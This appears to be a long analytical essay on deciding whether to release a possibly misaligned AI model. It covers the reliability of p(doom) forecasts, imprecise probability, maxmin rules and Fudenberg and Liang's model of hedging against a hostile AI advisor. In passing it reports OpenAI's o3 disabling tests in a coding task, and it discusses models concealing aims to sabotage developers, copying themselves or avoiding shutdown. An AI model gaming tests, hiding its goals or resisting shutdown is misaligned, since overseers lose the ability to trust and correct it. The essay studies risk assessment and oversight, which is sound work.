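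Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second problem with two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, but never reports less than 1%, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A judge scores both forecasters with the logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G. The two differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those, so luck on the other 99% outweighs the difference.

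In this calculation, F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their answers to the other 99% of questions would be identical, so luck on those questions would cancel out. By a similar approximation, the test would then need about a hundred thousand questions, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. A patient organizer could run such a test. But rarer events require more questions. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would take about ten million questions about events rarer than that. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic about detecting overestimates of moderately rare events, but right about very rare ones.

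They also argue that the scoring rule encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone whose honest estimate is a wide range therefore does best to report its mean, which a small chance of a high value can pull far above the median. A Bayesian would reply that the mean is the right figure for a decision, as in the case of the cosmologist and the simulated universe. It is less suitable for describing what the forecaster believes.

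### A forecaster's defence

One forecaster replied to the essay that people who refuse to give a probability are still estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and different readers will take "negligible" to mean different things. If two people give numbers, they can at least see how much they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is similarly vague, since they do not say by how much.

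In the reply's example, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% probability and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% probability and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. Their numbers show that the attack would shock the first person but would be roughly what the second expected.

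The first person's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the person's overall estimate. A defender could argue that this favours using numbers, because nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried". A critic could answer that the person made the numbers up, and that correcting one to fit the others would not make any of them better supported.

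People also misread these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then convert back into vague fears.

The defence is more persuasive where forecasters can see an estimate change over time. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were publishing articles saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was informative even though few comparable events had occurred in recent decades. But this was one question, and everyone learned the answer within three months, which gave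 a check on the forecast that nobody can make for a forecast of extinction.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Unlike a horse-racing tip, a law must be justified with reasons because people cannot ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. For example, a ban on companies publishing the weights of their models would mostly burden the people and businesses that benefit from open models.

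Savage's theorem does not answer this objection. If two people draw different credences from the same evidence, the theorem gives neither of them a reason to defer to the other. A regulator can therefore show that its estimates are coherent without giving a company any reason to accept them.

High stakes make the problem worse. If a catastrophe would kill billions of people, even a 1% probability would justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development, so the policy would depend entirely on a figure with no method behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept expected-utility reasoning for biological risks in Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026). They cite a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation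 would cost a dollar or two per person per year in most countries. Past epidemics give such estimates some support, and the precautions are cheap. In their view, estimates of AI extinction risk have no such support, and the measures some people propose would be very expensive.

Several readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot know that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would make extinction more likely. One reader argued that a policy should do well whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. Another imagined reliable news that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years, with no further details, and argued that humanity would be foolish not to prepare, even with no past cases or theory to guide it.

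Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this objection, saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, and that if anyone ever used low estimates to justify restrictions, those estimates would need the same scrutiny. Whether this is fair depends on what releasing a model is like. The government should have to make the case for stopping a release if it is like publishing a book, but the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough if releasing it is like selling a new medicine, because other people will bear the harm if it is not. Those people could also say that the belief that AI is safe is controversial, and that they reasonably reject it. The principle about reasonable disagreement does not settle which comparison is right, and I do not see how a better forecast could.

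*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, raises the related objection that demanding evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from being found. Suppose a government will require companies to open their models to inspectors only after someone has shown that the models are dangerous. If only an inspector could show this, the government will never act, however dangerous the models are.

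Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with part of this. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, along with resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors helps reduce uncertainty and has some value at almost any level of risk. They disagree with many advocates of AI safety about restrictions on development, which make sense only if the risk is fairly high.

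When they republished the essay on Normal Tech in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that current estimates of existential risk were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They added that they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they favour numerical forecasts on most subjects. Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has also produced much of the evidence about how accurate such forecasts are.

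### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament on threats to humanity that the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less.

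The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a larger and often-quoted gap from a separate project in 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned experts, a 250-fold difference, and ended at 0.12% and 20%, a 167-fold difference.

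The institute chose people who disagreed, so the size of this gap does not measure how far informed opinion varies. The gap's persistence is more informative, because both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer to a top question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species.

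Small changes in wording can affect estimates even more than worldview does, at least for people without expertise. titotal quotes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers showed members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of these answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds, and probably neither reflects a stable belief. The institute did not report giving the experts the same test, and they may be less suggestible.

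By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and none of those questions was about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
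|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the subject experts were almost equally accurate, and on AI the superforecasters did worse. This undercuts the original essay's advice that anyone using the tournament's risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters', on the grounds that specialists in forecasting tend to outperform subject experts.

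Individual forecasters in both groups easily outperformed a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts would help, because forecasters may share the same biases. Combining them did help on most short-run questions, but it cannot correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as these groups did with AI.

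A newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The miss is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the problems change from quarter to quarter and, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

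### From questions with answers to questions without them

In its tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI progress must also be underestimating the danger.

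The 2023 project suggests why. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time. Benchmark scores hardly test those beliefs, though they may bear on timing, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the skeptics by 2450. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but correct forecasts about AI in 2030 would not guarantee correct forecasts about catastrophe in 2100.

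*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project, now involving Tetlock, that tries to narrow the gap between questions whose answers become known and those whose answers do not. AI forecasters estimate the probability that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses can be observed if they happen, and might provide evidence about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10% within a decade. Even with the new project, it will be hard to tell which is closer to the truth, because we would still have to extrapolate from a good record on billion-pound losses to far larger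 ones, as with the terrorism data.

A regulator also needs to know how much a rule would reduce the risk, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won, and researchers do not yet know how much they have improved. An overall forecast of catastrophe can mislead a regulator because the risk depends on whether the government regulates, which violates act-state independence. For example, if forecasters give a low figure because they expect regulation, a government that uses the figure as a reason not to regulate would make it wrong.

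### How far the objection applies to a single model

A credence about one model has more support than a forecast about humanity because the model already exists. Its developers can run it thousands of times, read the logs, examine its internal workings and compare it with earlier models they trained in similar ways. This provides some evidence for each of the three ways to ground a probability, though not enough for any of them to produce a figure on its own. Earlier models make a useful reference class only if someone knows which of them were misaligned. Examining a model's internals yields a probability only with a theory that connects what the examiners see to what the model would do in untested situations.

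Judgement fares better in one respect, since reviewers can make predictions that resolve quickly. When OpenAI's o3 disabled the tests in a coding task, it left a trace that people could find. A reviewer could predict how often a new model will do the same in its first month of use, and others could score the prediction. A company could also train some models with hidden flaws, mix them with ordinary ones and see what probabilities its reviewers assign to each. Reviewers who did well would earn some trust. But sabotage by a model that conceals its aims may look nothing like a disabled test or a planted flaw, and the tournament is a reason not to assume that reviewers who can predict those can also predict sabotage. The two abilities are probably more closely linked here than in the tournament, because mild and severe failings arise from the same training, but how closely is still a matter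 of judgement.

An estimate of the probability that a model is misaligned is hard to check because usually only misalignment can be confirmed. Developers may discover that a model was misaligned if it sabotages them, but years of good behavior could mean either that it was aligned or that it never met a situation that would have triggered misaligned behavior. A reviewer who estimates a 2% chance of misalignment may therefore never learn that the model was aligned. A purely verbal rating, such as the one METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6, is even harder to score.

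A 2% estimate would take a long time to test even if every misaligned model were eventually found. Suppose a reviewer correctly gives each of 100 independent models a 2% probability of being misaligned. The chance that none of them is misaligned is 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). It would take about 150 models to bring the chance of finding no misaligned models below 5%, and about 300 if only half of the misaligned ones were ever found. No developer releases that many large models under the same conditions, and models from one company are not independent because they share data and methods. Even a whole career of results might not be enough to tell whether a reviewer who always said 2% was more accurate than one who always said 0.5%.

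The claim about legitimacy changes more than the claim about accuracy when the estimate is about a single model. A regulator can show a company the transcripts, test results and training records that led it to worry about the model, and the company can dispute them. Such evidence is much closer to the reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor demand than a survey of experts is. But the company holds most of it, so the public can examine it only if the company publishes it or the law requires disclosure. A ban on one model is also narrower than a halt to all development, though it may still cost the company a great deal.

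The regulator cannot show why the evidence supports an estimate of 2% rather than 0.5%, and with a threshold of 1%, the ban depends on that difference. If the evidence puts every reasonable estimate above the threshold, the regulator can make its case without an exact figure. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides, a company can fairly object that the regulator is imposing a judgement it has not justified, and people exposed to the model can make the same objection if the regulator allows the release.

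Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates is hard to follow in this last case. Inspections and incident reports are worth having at both 0.5% and 3.5%, but the regulator must also decide whether to permit the release. Deploying the model is the better choice at 0.5%, while withholding it is better at 3.5%. A limited release may lower the stakes without removing this conflict. The regulator still needs a way to choose when the evidence supports only a range, such as that between CSET's measures of Belief and Plausibility.

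## The view that decisions need a range or a worst case, not one number

If a reviewer can say only that the probability of misalignment is between 0.1% and 5%, supporters of the third position want the manager to work with the whole range or guard against its worst end. They object that giving the manager a single figure from the range would hide how little evidence lies behind it. Their case began with bets on coloured balls, where many sensible people make choices that no single probability can explain.

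### Bets that fit no single probability

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asks readers to imagine an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The reader chooses first between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
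|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. The chance of winning is one-third for bet I and two-thirds for bet IV, but it could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds for bet II and from one-third to one for bet III.

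Suppose such a person had subjective probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* for the three colours. Preferring I to II would mean *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III would mean *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, however much the person values $100. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair and so should not affect either choice.

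Ellsberg reported informal answers to hypothetical questions, not a controlled experiment. But many of the people he asked kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict. Savage, who had taken back his answers to Allais's questions, was among them the last time Ellsberg asked him.

The worst payoff is zero for all four bets, so avoiding it can't explain these people's choices. Ellsberg thought they were responding to what he called ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the information behind an estimate. Ambiguity can be high even when evidence is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts or its relevance is in doubt. For example, a model may have passed thousands of tests and still be a highly ambiguous case if nobody knows whether the tests would reveal hidden aims.

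### The maxmin rule

Imprecise probability uses a set or range of probabilities in place of a single number. A manager with such a set still needs a rule for choosing between acts. Under the maxmin rule, she finds each act's lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the set, then picks the act whose lowest value is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule a foundation like the one Anscombe and Aumann gave to single probabilities. They kept the framework of horse and roulette lotteries but weakened one assumption. In the older theory, someone who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether she gets the original gamble or the third one. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble has the same result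 in every state. A third gamble whose result depends on the state might offset the risks of one original gamble but not the other, which would be a good reason for her to change her preference.

They added a condition called uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two gambles must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and a player is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If she lets a fair coin pick the colour, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the ratio is. The weaker theory allows her to prefer using the coin, whereas a strict Bayesian who is indifferent between the colours gains nothing from it.

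Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences meet these and some more routine conditions if and only if she ranks each act *f* by

V(*f*) = min E_P[*u*(*f*)], taken over all probabilities *P* in a set *C*,

for some scale of utility *u* and some set *C*. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, only one closed and convex set fits her preferences. If the set has a single member, she is an ordinary Bayesian. Like Savage's theorem, this one does not tell anyone which probabilities to have.

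In the release decision, B is 1 and L is 99, so deploying is worth 1 − 100*p*. The reviewer's range runs from 0.1%, where deploying is worth +0.9, to 5%, where it is worth −4. Withholding is worth 0 at every probability. A manager who follows the maxmin rule compares the worst cases, −4 and 0, and withholds the model.

She might find it extreme to ignore the low end. A weighted rule gives a share *w* of the weight to the worst end and the rest to the best end, so that deploying is worth

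0.9(1 − *w*) − 4*w* = 0.9 − 4.9*w*.

This is above 0 only if *w* is less than about 18%. With equal weights, deploying is worth −1.55. The range extends so much further above the 1% threshold than below it that even a fairly optimistic manager would withhold.

Ellsberg's own rule gives weight ρ to the expected utility under the manager's best estimate and weight 1 − ρ to the lowest expected utility in the range. ρ measures her confidence in her best estimate. If that estimate is 0.5%, deploying is worth 0.5ρ − 4(1 − ρ), and she should deploy only if ρ is above 89%. If it is 2%, she should withhold however confident she is.

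The rule reproduces the choices between bets on coloured balls. If $100 has a utility of 6 and the best estimate of each colour's probability is one-third, then with ρ at one-quarter the four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, so bet I beats bet II and bet IV beats bet III. If the player then sees a sample from the urn and ρ rises to three-quarters, bet II's score rises to 1.5 and bet III's to 3.5, so the preferences stay the same but become weaker. As ρ approaches 1, the player behaves almost like a Bayesian.

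### Separating evidence against from lack of evidence

A range shows that the reviewer is unsure, but not whether she has good evidence of safety or hardly any evidence at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, proposes recording this difference with three numbers that add up to one: C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. For the brief's half-seen die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is 1 − N.

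Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to one. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing either way.

Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing C by C + N, so [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and finds three times as much reason to expect no catastrophe as to expect one, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence in either direction, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which expert gave it, and so cannot tell whether to pay for more research,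 which would make a great deal of sense in the second case but little in the first.

The same arithmetic might explain part of the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 forecasting project. The sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives a probability of 0.1%, and the concerned experts [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 25%. Both groups would see equally little evidence for catastrophe and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs also differ.

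The formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme. It assumes that what the expert doesn't know resembles what she knows. If she split her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the second triplet would give about 50% rather than 25%. The formula also gives 100% whenever N is zero, even if C is tiny.

Suppose a reviewer's triplet for misalignment is [0.001, 0.95, 0.049], so that Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 5%. The formula gives a probability of about 0.1%. A manager who applied the 1% threshold to that probability would deploy the model, but one who treated 0.1% and 5% as the ends of a range and followed the maxmin rule would withhold it. Lohn does not offer a rule for choosing between the two methods, and warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined the judgments of experts who disagree.

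Lohn shows how to combine two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent confidence that the catastrophe will not happen, and the experts are independent, the analyst multiplies their figures. This gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement that it will happen, 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement that it will not, and the remaining 0.29 for conflict. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

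The analyst might instead count the remainders as ignorance, or treat each expert as 30% reliable and count the other 70% as ignorance. If both experts have read the same evidence, multiplying would count that evidence twice, so Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging.

| What the analyst assumes about the experts | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
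| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, with shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two opening figures can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Much of that variation arises because nobody asked the experts what their remainders meant. This supports Lohn's main recommendation, that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. They would still have to choose a method for combining the answers. Reviewers of a single model have usually read the same test results, so pooling their estimates would be more suitable than multiplying them.

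Lohn admits that the methods can give paradoxical results. Suppose one reviewer is 99% certain that deception caused a strange test result, another is 99% certain that a labelling mistake did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a software bug. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and keeps the only explanation they share, so the analyst ends up certain that a bug was the cause, even though both reviewers thought that very unlikely.

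Lohn also concedes that experts who cannot estimate a probability reliably may be no better at estimating the strength of evidence, which they have had less practice doing. He recommends the method mainly because it helps people think and communicate about risk. A Bayesian could reply that a spread of probabilities would also distinguish an expert who knows a lot from one who knows little. Lohn answers that an analyst who draws such a spread has to give it a shape, such as a bell curve, and rarely has grounds for choosing one.

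### Limiting what a hostile AI can do

A decision-maker can sometimes improve the worst case without learning more about how likely it is. Fudenberg and Liang study how, in a model where a designer consults an AI about which patients to treat. The designer decides which patient attributes to reveal, and treats every set of patients in which the AI reports that at least half need treatment. As before, the report has to agree with the share of patients in each group who are known to need treatment.

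For each choice of attributes, Fudenberg and Liang calculate two payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the attributes are as useful as possible. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the facts are as unfavourable as the known shares allow. The designer gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. One can read α as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

In the example where 40% of patients need treatment, fully trusting the AI gives the designer a best payoff of 0.4 and a worst of −0.6, while not trusting it gives 0 in both cases. In an intermediate option, which Fudenberg and Liang call a hedge, the designer reveals only an attribute that picks out slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the designer to treat the remaining patients, who make up just over 80%, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than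 40% of all patients, which contradicts the known total. The AI can therefore cause only patients in the smaller group to be wrongly treated. The best payoff is about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2.

If α is the probability that the AI is misaligned, full trust is worth 0.4 − α and the hedge is worth 0.2 − 0.4α. The designer should trust the AI fully if α is below one-third, hedge if it is between one-third and one-half, and ignore the AI if it is above one-half. The hedge therefore raises the highest α at which the AI is worth using from 0.4 to 0.5.

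The best policy depends on the share of a group of patients who need treatment. If that share is below a third or above two-thirds, any improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount, and the designer should go straight from full trust to none when α passes one-half. In groups closer to an even split, the designer should hedge before withdrawing trust entirely, starting with the groups furthest from even as α rises. Hedging becomes worthwhile once α passes 12.5% in a group where 65% need treatment, but α has to reach about 48% where 52% need it, because a hedge there leaves the AI influence over only 4% of the patients.

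A designer who can also limit how informative an attribute might be can do better still. Suppose a quarter of patients need treatment. For intermediate values of α, the best attribute could prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient does not. Even if a hostile AI steers treatment to the wrong patients, some of them will benefit. The designer should then trust the AI fully if α is below 37.5%, trust it partially up to about 67%, and ignore it above that.

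These results combine the Bayesian and worst-case approaches. The designer can assign a single probability to the AI being hostile, and considers extremes only when working out what a hostile AI could do. A designer who cared only about the worst case would set α to 1 and never consult the AI. Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the designer decides only once.

### Whether the worst case forbids too much

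Critics of the maxmin rule say it would stop people from doing almost anything new. If the range reaches 5%, the manager must withhold any model for which L is more than 19 times B, however low the rest of the range is. If she treated the 99.7% Plausibility in Lohn's second triplet as the top of a range, she could deploy a model only if L was less than about 0.3% of B.

A smaller release makes deployment acceptable only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. If a pilot with a tenth of the customers reduces B to 0.1 and L to 9.9, deploying is still worth −0.4 at 5%. If monitoring and restricted access cut L to 1 while B is 0.1, the pilot is worth 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.045 even at 5%, and the manager can go ahead. A supporter of the rule could count this in its favour, since the rule gives the company a strong reason to limit the damage a misaligned model could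 do.

Withholding the model can have a bad worst case too. Suppose customers who cannot use the company's model will use a rival's, and the chance of the rival's model causing a loss of 50 is between 0 and 10%. If releasing the company's model would prevent this, the worst expected value of withholding it is −5, compared with −4 for deploying it, so the maxmin manager should deploy it. If she overlooked the rival, she would withhold it. Ellsberg noticed that people tend to overlook the uncertainties of carrying on as they are, and that his rule would therefore often favour current practice over innovation, even when current practice is very risky.

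Ellsberg rejected the pure maxmin rule because it ignores the evidence about which probabilities in the range are more credible, so his own rule gives some weight to the best estimate. He imagines a follower of Savage objecting that the best estimate already accounts for the bad possibilities, so giving the worst one extra weight counts it twice. Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker answers that he would rely on his best estimate if he were betting pennies, but that when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose. This makes his caution understandable, but a Bayesian can still say that L already includes the higher stakes.

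### When learning widens a range

New evidence usually narrows a range, as when a player sees a sample from the urn. But it can also widen one, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the company has a hundred models, knows that exactly two are misaligned, and picks one by a fair lottery. Before the manager learns which model was picked, her probability that it is misaligned is exactly 2%. But her evidence about any particular model supports only a range from 0.1% to 5%, so when she learns that the lottery picked number 37, her probability widens from 2% to that range.

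If L is 24, the threshold is 4%. Before she learns the number, deploying is worth 1 − 25 × 0.02 = +0.5, so she should release the model. After she learns it, deploying is worth −0.25 at the worst end, so under the maxmin rule she must withhold the model. This would happen whatever the number was, so by her present standards she would do better to release the model without looking at the label. A Bayesian with no reason to single out any number would stay at 2% and release the model whether or not she looked.

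A defender of ranges can say that the lottery and the label raise different questions, and that a precise answer about the lottery does not improve the evidence about number 37. This explains why the range widens, but the manager still has to decide whether to look. She could commit in advance to releasing whichever model comes up and ignore her later judgement, or she could accept that some free and accurate information is worth avoiding. Both options are uncomfortable for a company that wants its reviewers to find out as much as they can.

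### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a series of bets to argue that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. The problem he raises can arise when the manager decides whether to release the model. Suppose that right after she decides, an insurer will offer her a contract. It costs 0.5 and pays 100 if the model is misaligned, whether or not she released it, and the payment would fully make up for the harm.

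| Choice | Model aligned | Model misaligned | Lowest expected value, for *p* from 0.1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy only | 1 | −99 | −4 |
| Buy the contract only | −0.5 | 99.5 | −0.4 |
| Do both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager follows the maxmin rule and judges each offer on its own, she refuses both and gives up a certain gain of 0.5. A Bayesian, who has a single probability, would always accept at least one, because deploying is worthwhile at any probability below 1% and the contract is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%.

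The same problem arises for a more permissive rule, which allows any act that is best under at least one probability in the range. It lets the manager refuse to deploy, because withholding is better at 5%, and then refuse the contract, because it is a bad buy at 0.1%.

The manager can avoid the loss by planning ahead. She knows that she will want the contract if she deploys the model, because it would raise her lowest expected value from −4 to 0.5, and that she will not want it if she withholds the model. She therefore compares a certain 0.5 from deploying with 0 from withholding, so she deploys the model and buys the contract.

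Elga would object that she now buys the contract only because she has already deployed the model. Her earlier choice has not changed the probability of misalignment or the value of money to her, so it should not affect what the contract is worth. A defender of maxmin can answer that the contract is worth more to her after she deploys because it cancels a risk she has taken on, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions allow for this kind of hedging. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga says that his passage on a similar rule, choosing the option with the largest minimal expected utility, needed correcting.

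Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices. This seems right for one person who can foresee the later choices, but a large company has more difficulty. If one committee decides on releases and another on insurance, and each follows the maxmin rule without considering the other, they will together refuse the sure gain.

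### Who chooses the range

A reviewer who says "between 0.1% and 5%" has made two judgements instead of one, and a critic can ask why the top is 5% rather than 3% or 10%. Ellsberg accepted that the range, the best estimate and the confidence placed in that estimate are all subjective. The maxmin rule also still uses a precise threshold. With B at 1 and L at 99, the manager should deploy if the top of the range is 0.9% and withhold if it is 1.1%. A reviewer may find it as hard to choose between those two figures as between two best estimates.

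In defence of ranges, Ellsberg suggested, without testing it, that a person's best guess might change almost hourly with mood, while their view of the worst they could reasonably expect might be much steadier. If this is true of reviewers, they would answer more consistently when asked whether 5% is a reasonable estimate of the probability that a model is misaligned than when asked for the exact probability.

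A range may also be easier to agree on. A developer who puts the probability of misalignment at 0.5% and a regulator who puts it at 2% might each accept the other's figure as reasonable. If they also accept the maxmin rule, they should both decide against release, because 2% is above the threshold. But a developer who foresees this has a motive to insist that 2% is unreasonable, and a regulator who wants to stop the release has a motive to call 5% reasonable.

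## When an estimate and a known failure rate of the same size call for different decisions

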